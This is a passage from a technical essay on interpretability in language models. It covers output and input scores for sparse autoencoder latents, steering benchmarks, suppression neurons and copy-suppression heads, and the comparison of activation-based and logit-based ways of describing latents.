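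The "primary" latent at layer 8, which made the model write "school" over and over, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent at layer 22 has the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top five tokens are all forms of "hair", but the input score of 0 means that they aren't among the tokens on which it fires most strongly. With moderate amplification of this latent, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. With strong amplification, it wrote only "hair".

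In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the typical input score was high in the first half of the layers and close to zero in the last third. Output scores showed the opposite pattern, and both scores were low around the middle. The high early input scores depend on Gemma's tied matrix, as do its output pass rates in the early layers. Arad and colleagues tested no untied models.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Those that did often promoted a word that tends to follow the one they detect. One at layer 18 fires on forms of "contact" and has an output score of 0.22, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses". Amplifying one at layer 20 that fires on "mission" produced "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" count towards the output score because they are among the latents' top 20 tokens, although the highest-ranked tokens describe the input. It would therefore be wrong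 to say that the layer 18 latent promotes "contact", despite its fairly high output score.

Strong amplification also makes it easier for logit weights to look right. Write the final residual stream as $r + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the amount added and $r$ is everything else. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalisation removes the extra length and leaves only the direction:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r + \alpha d) \;\to\; W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d)$$

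The right-hand side is the same set of scores that Arad and colleagues use to choose the 20 tokens. In the last layer, strong enough amplification must therefore make the latent's top token the top prediction, even if the latent hardly affects ordinary text. Something similar happens in earlier layers, because later blocks normalise their input, so their output can't keep growing with $\alpha$. With enough amplification, even the "primary" latent should promote "primary". So the output score partly reflects how large an amplification of 10 times $a_{\max}$ is compared with what the remaining layers add. Ablations don't have this problem, since they remove only what the latent contributed.

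### Do high output scores mean better steering?

Arad and colleagues wanted the output score mainly for choosing latents to steer with. They amplified each latent on 50 short prompts, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and counted how many were among the latent's top 20 tokens. They picked the strength that gave the best trade-off between this count and fluency. Without selection, the texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 matching tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no clear improvement. Part of the gain comes from depth, since keeping only latents from later layers raised the average to about 0.8.

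This is a weak test of the score, because the same 20 tokens define both the score and the measure of success. A latent that raises its top tokens after one prompt will usually raise them after others.

AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods, provides a more independent test. It pairs each latent with a concept, and a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

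| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31 the score rises steadily from 0.387 to 0.470, a gain of 21%. At layer 20 it rises by 86%, but unevenly, possibly because few latents that early in the model reach the highest threshold. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that AxBench originally reported for sparse autoencoders, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own runs without selection already scored well above those, so much of the threefold gain came from something other than the output score.

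The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Each latent stands for one concept, so discarding a latent also discards its concept, and the average covers the remaining concepts, which are easier to steer. The other methods were scored on the full set of concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about 1.07.

A follow-up study suggests that the link to logit weights isn't what makes a latent good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries on middle layers of three models. They compared the output score with a measure that uses no list of tokens. It takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, averages their negative log-probabilities,

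$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

and records how much this average changes when one amplifies the latent. A large change in either direction means that the latent makes the head of the distribution sharper or flatter, whichever tokens are in it. Steering scores, on the AxBench scale, were as follows:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
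| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score helped in all three models, which extends Arad and colleagues' result beyond Gemma, but the measure without a token list did better in each. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best, which may have given their measure an advantage. Also, logit weights describe the fewest latents in the middle layers. Near the end of the model, the two measures might well pick out many of the same latents.

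### Suppression

Neither the single-token ablations nor the output score could have identified a suppression latent. Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder vectors point towards a token's embedding. In Gemma, the decoder vector of a latent that suppresses a token points away from that token's embedding, so the latent wouldn't qualify. They also tested only for falls in the target's logit, whereas removing a suppression latent should make the logit rise.

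The output score uses only the top of the ranking, and suppression barely shows on the neutral prompt because most tokens are already improbable there. If "hair" has a probability of one in a million after "In my experience,", a latent that eliminates it lowers the probability by only one in a million. Two latents that point in opposite directions, like many of the dense pairs that Sun and colleagues found, could therefore get very different output scores, one high and one near zero, even though they push the same logits by similar amounts. The alphabet latents that suppress a letter are untested for the same reason.

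Ablations can be more informative on prompts where the token is likely. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the start of a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent whose activity was most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed that probability, but removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

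This latent was holding "Turkish" back, but it may not be a suppression latent in the sense of having a strongly negative logit weight for that word. For a small change in the last layer, again with the scale held fixed, removing a latent changes the log-probability of token $v$ by about

$$-\frac{z}{s}\left[(W_U d)_v - \sum_u p_u\,(W_U d)_u\right]$$

The sum is the average logit weight of all tokens, weighted by each token's probability in that text. So a latent lowers a token's probability whenever the token's logit weight is below this average, even if the weight is positive. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.9 and a logit weight of 1, and "dog" has a probability of 0.1 and a logit weight of 0.9. The average is 0.99, so the latent makes "dog" less likely even though it raises the logit of "dog". The latent in the Turkish example could have been promoting a competing answer.

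In earlier layers, the full gradient of the log-probability replaces the bracket and includes the response of later layers. Guo and colleagues computed this gradient for four pairs of models and dictionaries. When an ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how a latent's activity varies with the answer were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, at least partly because they predict no change for a latent that is inactive at the last position of the prompt. Guo and colleagues didn't include logit weights in this comparison. Including them would show how often the direct effect alone predicts the right direction at each depth.

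A proper test of suppression latents would start from the tokens with the lowest logit weights and find texts where those tokens are plausible and the latent fires. If the latent suppresses them, removing it should raise their logits relative to the median token, not only relative to a competing token that the latent promotes.

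## Why would a model suppress tokens?

Lowering a token's logit can make a prediction either sharper or flatter. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a latent subtracts 1 from one of the logits:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Second logit lowered by 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
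| First logit lowered by 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.01 |

Lowering the runner-up concentrates the probability on the favourite, and lowering the favourite spreads it out. For small changes, the effect on the entropy $H$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \ell_v} = -p_v\,(\ln p_v + H)$$

so lowering token $v$ flattens the prediction if $p_v$ is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41 here, and sharpens it if $p_v$ is below. A latent that suppresses years would do the first where a year is the likely next token and the second where a year is an outside possibility. Its logit weights are the same in both cases.

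Whether either change is useful depends on how accurate the prediction was. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next. If token $v$ follows in a fraction $q_v$ of similar contexts, then the gradient of this loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_v} = p_v - q_v$$

Lowering a token's logit helps when the rest of the model gives that token too much probability. The proposed explanations of suppression differ mainly in why the rest of the model would do this.

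### Neurons that fire when their tokens come next

A suppression neuron can fire more often when the tokens it suppresses make sense in the context. Gurnee and colleagues found that a GPT-2 neuron that suppresses year tokens fires far more often when the next token is in fact a year. They suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain.

Suppressing tokens can reduce loss when the other components make those tokens too likely. For example, a neuron might fire in contexts where a year follows 60% of the time, but where the other components together give years a probability of 80%. Lowering all the year logits by 0.98 brings the probability down to 60%. The average loss for predicting whether a year comes next then falls from 0.78 to 0.67, even though the neuron lowers the probability of the right answer 60% of the time.

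Gurnee and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Their ensemble hypothesis is that each neuron makes a rough estimate with its own errors, and that the sum of these estimates is more reliable than any one of them. For example, averaging 16 estimates with independent errors cuts the typical error to a quarter. The activation of a GPT-2 neuron hardly goes below zero, so a prediction neuron can add evidence for a token but not against it. The ensemble therefore needs some neurons with negative logit weights to revise its estimate downwards.

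The gain is smaller if the neurons' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error can't fall below 71% of a single neuron's, however many neurons there are. Some correlation is likely because neurons in neighbouring layers receive nearly the same residual stream.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested part of this hypothesis with the ending "-ing". They recorded the activations of the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons just before the final token of a passage, then trained linear classifiers to predict from them whether "ing" came next. Every classifier that used several neurons did better than any that used one. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which again suggests that suppression neurons fire when the tokens they suppress are likely.

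The result shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but it doesn't show that the model combines them as the classifier does. The classifier learned its own weights and could use a suppression neuron's activity as evidence for "ing". Some classifiers were more accurate than the model, but their task was easier, with two possible answers instead of a whole vocabulary. A more direct test would be to remove the suppression neurons and check whether the model becomes overconfident about the tokens they suppress.

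### Sharpening, flattening and erasing in the last layers

Lad and colleagues also propose that language models work in four stages, the last of which they call residual sharpening. In 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. Suppression neurons are most common in the final layers, where the MLPs also write their largest outputs. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features that the model no longer needs, make tokens that don't fit less likely, or adjust the model's confidence.

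Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer and measured the entropy to see whether the last layers sharpen the prediction. In some models, notably Pythia, the entropy rises near the end, so the last layers flatten the prediction and "sharpening" is a misleading name for what happens there. The arithmetic above shows that suppression could make the prediction either sharper or flatter. But the measurement covers whole layers, which also contain attention heads, prediction neurons and entropy neurons. Lad and colleagues didn't remove the suppression neurons by themselves, so the rise in entropy may have another cause.

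Late layers are a natural place for deletion, because a vector that an earlier block wrote stays in the residual stream until a later block adds its negative. Otherwise, a vector that was useful for an intermediate step would reach the unembedding and change the logits.

Some evidence suggests that late layers do react to earlier predictions in this way. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments on factual prompts, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top token. They lowered it most where an attention layer had raised it most, and less when that attention layer's output was replaced. Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour in single neurons. They removed an attention head, took the 2% of cases in which the last MLP layer compensated most for the loss, and picked the neuron that contributed most to the compensation in each case. Most of these neurons had been lowering the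 token's logit before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. Because they picked the neurons for compensating, the finding shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

Neuron weights show a similar pattern. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the median cosine similarity between the linear input vector and the output vector is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. They call neurons of the second kind depletion neurons, because such a neuron detects a direction and then removes some of it. If the stream contains an amount $x$ of a direction $u$, and the neuron writes $-c\,x\,u$, then what remains is

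$$x\,u - c\,x\,u = (1-c)\,x\,u$$

With $c = 0.2$, every prediction loses a fifth of its strength, so the correction is larger for stronger predictions. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that depletion neurons carry out the residual sharpening stage. A direction that a neuron depletes need not correspond to any set of tokens.

If a neuron suppresses tokens to erase leftover information, it should fire whenever that information is present, whether or not the matching tokens could come next. If it does so for calibration, to correct overconfidence, it should fire mostly where those tokens are plausible. Gurnee and colleagues found a firing pattern that fits calibration better, at least for the neurons they examined.

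### Copy suppression in attention heads

The most complete account of suppression concerns an attention head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, written 10.7 (both numbers start from zero). It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
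2. At the current position, head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Other tokens gain, including the right answer, "war".

An attention head reads a vector $x_t$ at each position it attends to, multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, and adds the result to the stream in proportion to its attention $\alpha$. The direct effect on the logits is therefore

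$$\Delta\ell \approx \frac{\alpha}{s}\,W_U W_{OV}\,x_t$$

In head 10.7, the entry for the attended token is among the ten lowest for 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The second step also follows from the weights. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a vector representing the prediction of one token, that same token was the strongest match among all possible source tokens in 96% of cases.

They then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours. On ordinary web text, the two behaviours preserved 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. The suppression also lowers the model's loss overall. Half of the head's benefit comes from the 5% of cases where it mattered most, and about 80% of a sample of those cases were copy suppression. In one, a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head lowered the model's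 prediction of a third "Adobe".

McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration and found that most heads in GPT-2 small reduce entropy and make the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 does the reverse.

The paper's chart shows the head reducing overconfidence, but according to one sentence in the text, the model becomes underconfident when the head's effect is removed, which would imply the opposite. The entropy result agrees with the chart, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

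Better calibration could still be a by-product of these heads rather than the reason they form. McDougall and colleagues list three possible reasons: to limit overconfidence, to correct early heads that copy words too readily, or to stop a model with tied embeddings from predicting the current token again. Tied embeddings can't be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, whose embeddings aren't tied. To test whether suppression corrects early copying, they proposed checking whether the two develop together during training.

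Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, carried out a test of this kind. Their prompts were unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, for example, the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, Pythia-160M prefers the repeated name, and at its worst it chooses correctly only 32% of the time. A group of attention heads was already copying the repeated name at that point, and cancelling what these heads contributed on each prompt improved the model's preference. The head that later does most to correct the error was almost inactive:

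| Pythia-160M | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name |
|---|---|---|
| At its worst (step 2,000) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 85% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the mature head's weights into the early model, which closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name across three sizes of Pythia. So copying comes first and suppression then corrects it, as the second theory predicts. But the order doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop, and they chose the head because it helps on this one task.

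A component can suppress tokens without receiving an earlier prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which a copying head and a suppressing head work in parallel. The suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output, but it still makes small corrections to what the copying head does. The two heads work more like an ensemble than like the three steps in GPT-2.

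Suppression does not always help. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth. Some heads suppressed the correct answer. Removing them raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 54.6% to 61.4%. Wang chose these heads because they suppressed the correct answer on similar prompts, so a gain is unsurprising, but it held on new prompts. One group of these heads promoted the correct answer when the task was to give antonyms. A head that helps on average over the training text can therefore reduce accuracy on a particular task, especially one as unusual as labelling pairs of numbers. Most of these heads are in early and middle layers, so they may have little in common with late suppression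 latents.

### Suppression latents in attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found latents that match head 10.7. They trained their dictionaries on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end, before the layer's output matrix $W_O$ mixes them. Each decoder vector $d_i$ therefore has one segment $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of the latent is

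$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

The logit weights of latent $i$ are $W_U W_O d_i$. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, some latents, such as latent 1610, have a strongly negative logit weight for a token that occurs in the text. Earlier copies of that token activate these latents, and head 10.7 accounts for the largest share of their decoder vectors.

All three observations fit copy suppression, but they come from weights and from tracing what activates the latents. Kissane and colleagues report no ablation of a suppression latent. They did ablate a latent that promotes "board" in a two-layer model, and 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. Ablating latent 1610 would show whether the suppressed token's logit rises, and whether the model's loss goes up or down.

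A dictionary also represents copy suppression less compactly than the head does. Head 10.7 can lower the logit of almost any token, depending on where it attends, whereas a latent always writes in the same direction. A dictionary might therefore need a separate latent for each token or small group of tokens, and rare tokens would probably not get one.

Such latents may be missing. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of GPT-2 small with their reconstructions on the same kind of two-name sentences, and in late layers this increased the model's preference for the correct name. Head 10.7 normally lowers the correct name on this task because other heads are copying it, so losing that suppression in the reconstruction would increase the preference. But the reconstructions also changed the rest of the model's prediction considerably, and Kissane and colleagues didn't investigate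 the cause.

The closest recent work is Sun and colleagues' study of alphabet latents, some of which suppress tokens with a given first letter. They trained a new dictionary for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B after removing the space spanned by the dense latents, and almost no dense latents appeared in it. So the directions of the dense alphabet latents are part of the model, not an artifact of training the dictionary. This doesn't explain why the model suppresses tokens. Where two latents form an opposite pair, the suppression may not need a separate explanation, since one latent could represent evidence for a letter and the other evidence against it.

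No published study seems to have tested any of these explanations by intervening on latents. The evidence for the ensemble hypothesis and residual sharpening comes from neurons and whole layers, the evidence for erasure comes from neurons and MLP layers, and copy suppression was tested on attention heads. To test whether a latent improves calibration, one could collect the contexts where it fires and measure how often the tokens it suppresses come next. One could then compare those frequencies with the probabilities the model gives the tokens, with and without the latent. If the latent corrects overconfidence, the probabilities should be closer to the frequencies when it is present.

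### Why these latents are easy to mislabel

A suppression latent often fires on text that is full of the tokens it suppresses. If a latent behaves like the year neurons in GPT-2, the passages that activate it most will tend to continue with a year. A person or language model reading these passages would probably label it "predicts years", even though the latent suppresses years.

Statistics can mislead in the same way. Suppose years make up 1% of all next tokens but 60% of those that follow when the latent is active. The latent's activity then strongly predicts years, even though the latent lowers the probability the model gives them. Copy suppression can also mislead, because the suppressed token appears earlier in the passage. A latent that suppresses "Adobe" would fire in articles about Adobe and could easily be labeled "Adobe".

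The lowest logit weights show the sign of a latent's effect, but they are hard to interpret without other evidence. Bloom and Lin found that the lowest tokens of a typical latent in GPT-2 small have nothing obvious in common. If 50,000 weights followed a bell curve, the lowest would be about four standard deviations below the average by chance, so a few very negative weights are weak evidence of suppression. The evidence is much stronger if the lowest tokens are related, their weights are well below that level, and removing the latent raises their probabilities.

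## Why describe these latents by their logit effects?

The usual way to label a latent is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. One can also label it by the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The latent's direct effect on the logits is, up to a scale, its activation $z(x)$ on a text $x$ times its logit weights $W_U d$. The first kind of label, called input-centric, describes the function $z(x)$, and the second, called output-centric, describes the list $W_U d$. An early latent that detects the word "hair" has a simple function and a list of little use, whereas many late latents seem to have a complicated function and a useful list.

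### The argument

A latent in the last few layers has little computation after it that could transform its output, so its logit weights describe nearly all of its effect.

By that depth, though, $z(x)$ can be very hard to describe. A late latent that promotes "hair" is useful wherever "hair" is a likely next word, such as after "She brushed her", after "a single strand of", or after "angel" in a pasta recipe. These texts share a likely next word but no topic or grammatical pattern, and the model needed most of its layers to work out that word. An accurate input-centric description would have to summarise that computation, while the output-centric description is the single word "hair".

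*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for "output features", latents that cause an easily described property of the model's output. Their example is a latent at layer 32 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. When it is active, the model writes words associated with reputation, but they found no simple description of the texts that activate it. They tested descriptions by asking a language model to pick out the activating texts from a mixture, and this latent scored 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. They expect this problem to grow in more capable models, where the computation behind $z(x)$ may be too complex to summarise while the latent's effect on the output stays simple.

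Another of their latents, at layer 40, has the automatic, input-centric description "Verbs and verb-related phrases indicating necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", which scored 0.63 on the same test. The description of a layer 5 latent as firing on feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95. The word "to" often follows words for necessity, ability, preparedness and opportunity ("need to", "able to", "ready to"). If the layer 40 latent promotes "to", that would be a much simpler description, but Paulo and colleagues don't give its logit weights.

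Even a perfect description of the text that activates a latent would not be enough to infer its effect, because the decoder vector is separate from the encoder vector. We have already seen a latent that detects "contact" and promotes "lenses", and neurons that suppress years where a year is likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that neurons GPT-4 had labelled from activating text had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels. Anyone who wants to steer a model with a latent needs to know the latent's effect.

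Paulo and colleagues add that causal knowledge tends to hold up better than correlations when the kind of text changes. Logit weights are an example, since they don't depend on the text.

### Motor neurons and "say X"

Researchers often explain this difference between early and late units by comparing them to sensory and motor neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe neurons in a model's early layers as similar to sensory neurons because they respond to shallow patterns in the input, mostly short sequences of words. Neurons in the late layers are more like motor neurons because they promote or suppress sets of tokens in the next-token distribution.

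A latent that promotes or suppresses tokens is like a motor neuron, which makes particular muscle fibres contract. People bend the same finger to type, hold a cup and scratch, so a list of the occasions on which the neuron fires would be long and varied, but its effect is always the same contraction. The comparison is inexact because a motor neuron has its own muscle fibres, whereas all the latents in a model add to the same logits. Whether the model writes a promoted token therefore also depends on everything else that is active.

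In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use labels that reflect this distinction. They draw attribution graphs, with arrows that show how the latents behind a prediction influence one another. Their dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The easiest latents to label were input features, which fire on particular tokens and are common in early layers, and output features, which promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Labels for output features have the form "say X". Labelling latents in the middle layers took more work and could draw on the text that activates them, their logit effects and the other latents they connect to.

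In one graph, an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Early latents that fire on the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote acronyms with the right letter in the right place, including some labelled "say \_A" and "say DA\_". These in turn activate a latent labelled "say DAG". Texts where "DAG" comes next could include the names of many unrelated organisations, as well as computer science papers about directed acyclic graphs, so a label based on their topics would probably be vague or too narrow.

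The same graph shows why the argument applies mainly to late latents. The "Analytics" latents also raise the logit of "DAG", but mostly through the "say" latents in layer 13 and later. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" latents' activations, and either change weakened the "say DA\_" latents. Labeling an "Analytics" latent "say DAG" would be a mistake, because the latent helps produce that token only when "Analytics" is part of a title that the model is abbreviating.

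A model can also contain one latent for the presence of a word and another for predicting it next. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which another post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as turning a feature X into a feature say(X). Both latents would tend to fire in passages full of X, so their activating texts could look very similar. Their logit weights should differ more, although in a model with tied embeddings a latent for the presence of X can also have X as its top token.

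### Three ways to write a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each kind of description works. In all three of their methods, a language model (GPT-4o mini) writes the description, but it receives different data:

- **MaxAct** uses the sentences that activate the latent most strongly, which is the standard input-centric method.
- **VocabProj** uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
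- **TokenChange** sets the latent to a high activation on 32 random passages and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

VocabProj uses a latent's direct effect on the logits, while TokenChange uses the total effect of amplifying the latent. MaxAct requires running the model on a large amount of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that VocabProj takes about 1/140 as much computation as MaxAct for all the MLP units in Gemma-2-2B.

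They then scored each description in two ways. In the input evaluation, another language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the latent's peak activation is higher on average in the first five sentences. It fails if the latent stays inactive on all ten, so useless descriptions of rarely active latents should pass close to 0% of the time rather than 50%.

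The output evaluation amplifies the described latent while the model continues short prompts such as "I think", and does the same with two randomly chosen latents. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the description, so guessing would score 33%. The amplification strength varies by latent so that each changes the next-token distribution by about the same amount.

These scores are percentages for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over all layers. In rows that combine methods, the explainer receives the raw data from each method, except in the last row, which combines three finished descriptions.

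| Description | Residual stream, input | Residual stream, output | MLP, input | MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 53.1 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 46.6 |
| MaxAct and VocabProj | 66.9 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 38.6 |
| MaxAct and TokenChange | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 |
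| All three, raw data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

Among the single methods, MaxAct did best on both input evaluations and one of the output-centric methods did best on both output evaluations. The margins of error are about two points, so the differences for the residual stream are real but modest. They look larger after a correction for guessing. If the judge either recognises the right set or picks one at random, then a score of $S$ means that it recognised a share

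$$\frac{S - 1/3}{2/3}$$

of the latents. That is 24% with MaxAct descriptions and 35% with VocabProj. Joining all three descriptions raises it to 50%. So logit weights gave better descriptions of the effect than activating text did, but on their own they still failed for about two thirds of the latents. In the MLP dictionaries, the MaxAct score of 35.1% is hardly distinguishable from guessing, and no method did well.

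The output-centric methods don't always have a clear lead. In the MLP dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, the output scores were 49.6% for MaxAct, 48.2% for VocabProj and 53.1% for TokenChange. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, they were 44.1%, 42.8% and 43.4%. The margins of error were two to three points, so VocabProj and MaxAct did about equally well in both cases.

All these averages include early and middle layers, where we should not expect logit weights to work well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues plot the scores by groups of layers and report that VocabProj's output score is lower in early layers and gradually improves. A comparison limited to late layers might therefore favour VocabProj more. But a judge may find the effects of late latents easier to recognise, in which case MaxAct's score would also rise with depth and VocabProj's lead might not grow.

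Each evaluation is also somewhat biased towards methods that use the same kind of data. MaxAct and the input evaluation both use activations, while TokenChange and the output evaluation both use amplification. VocabProj is less affected because its tokens come from the weights. Half of the output evaluation's texts come from setting the latent to a negative value, even though latents in these dictionaries are never negative, so these texts probably give the judge little information about what the latent normally does.

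Human raters ranked the methods in the same overall order. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 latents in Gemma-2-2B, and they preferred MaxAct for describing what activates a latent, VocabProj for describing its effect, and a combination of all three methods for describing both. VocabProj's ratings for describing effects were slightly lower than expected, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to how hard it is for people to notice small changes across many texts.

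### A latent for "war" in business text

The main example in the paper is a latent that fires mostly on text about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. Someone who saw only the activating text would expect the latent to promote financial terms, while the promoted tokens alone would suggest that it fires in accounts of battles. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the latent helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

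Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents by hand, half from MLP dictionaries and half from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, they described different but compatible aspects of the latent. For example, one latent at layer 19 fires on references to political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a more general concept than the activating text did. The remaining 13% had no clear connection.

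These shares probably overstate the agreement, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both evaluations. A latent whose effect can't be guessed from its activating text would tend to fail one of the evaluations, and the choice of description matters most for such latents. The sample also covers all depths, and the paper doesn't report separate shares for late layers.

Some of the 13% may be errors by the explainer. For one latent at layer 19, the MaxAct description was "notable locations, organizations, or events", and the VocabProj description was about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. The TokenChange description mentions the word "general". So the latent may just promote "general" and its variants, and the explainer may have expanded these into a theme. Reading the token list directly would avoid this kind of mistake.

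Output-centric descriptions also work for the many dictionary latents with no known activating text, which researchers often call dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma-2-2B and built test prompts from their VocabProj and TokenChange results. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. One latent at layer 23, whose top tokens all related to games and players, fired on a line about player choices and branching stories. Amplifying it made the model write about games.

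This test was generous because each latent was tested on about 1,600 prompts and any activation counted as a success. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and one token, which hardly ever occurs as a complete text. Without a comparison to random prompts, we can't tell how much the token lists contributed.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a way to score output-centric descriptions without the three-way choice. A subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the latent amplified. A second model, the scorer, then reads each continuation, and the score measures how much more probable the description $\mathbf{z}$ is to the scorer after the amplified text $\mathbf{i}$ than after the normal text $\mathbf{g}$:

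$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{g})\big]$$

Suppose the scorer assigns the description "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 50 after amplified text. The ratio is 20, so the score is $\ln 20$, or about 3. A description that is equally probable after both texts scores zero, even if it is accurate.

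Strong amplification can make almost any latent look easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare scores only at a fixed intervention strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the intervention. They tested latents from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised dictionary. Descriptions also scored higher when paired with their own latents than when assigned at random.

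They then compared these scores with those of input-centric descriptions of the same latents, which they scored with a test called fuzzing. In this test, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to decide whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The correlation between the two scores was slightly negative, so latents with worse input-centric descriptions had, on average, somewhat better output-centric ones.

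The slight correlation fits the idea that some latents are mainly about the output, but it is weak evidence. Many latents could still be described well by both methods, and many by neither. All the latents also came from one fairly late layer, so the result doesn't show whether output-centric descriptions improve relative to input-centric ones towards the end of the model.

### The case for activating text

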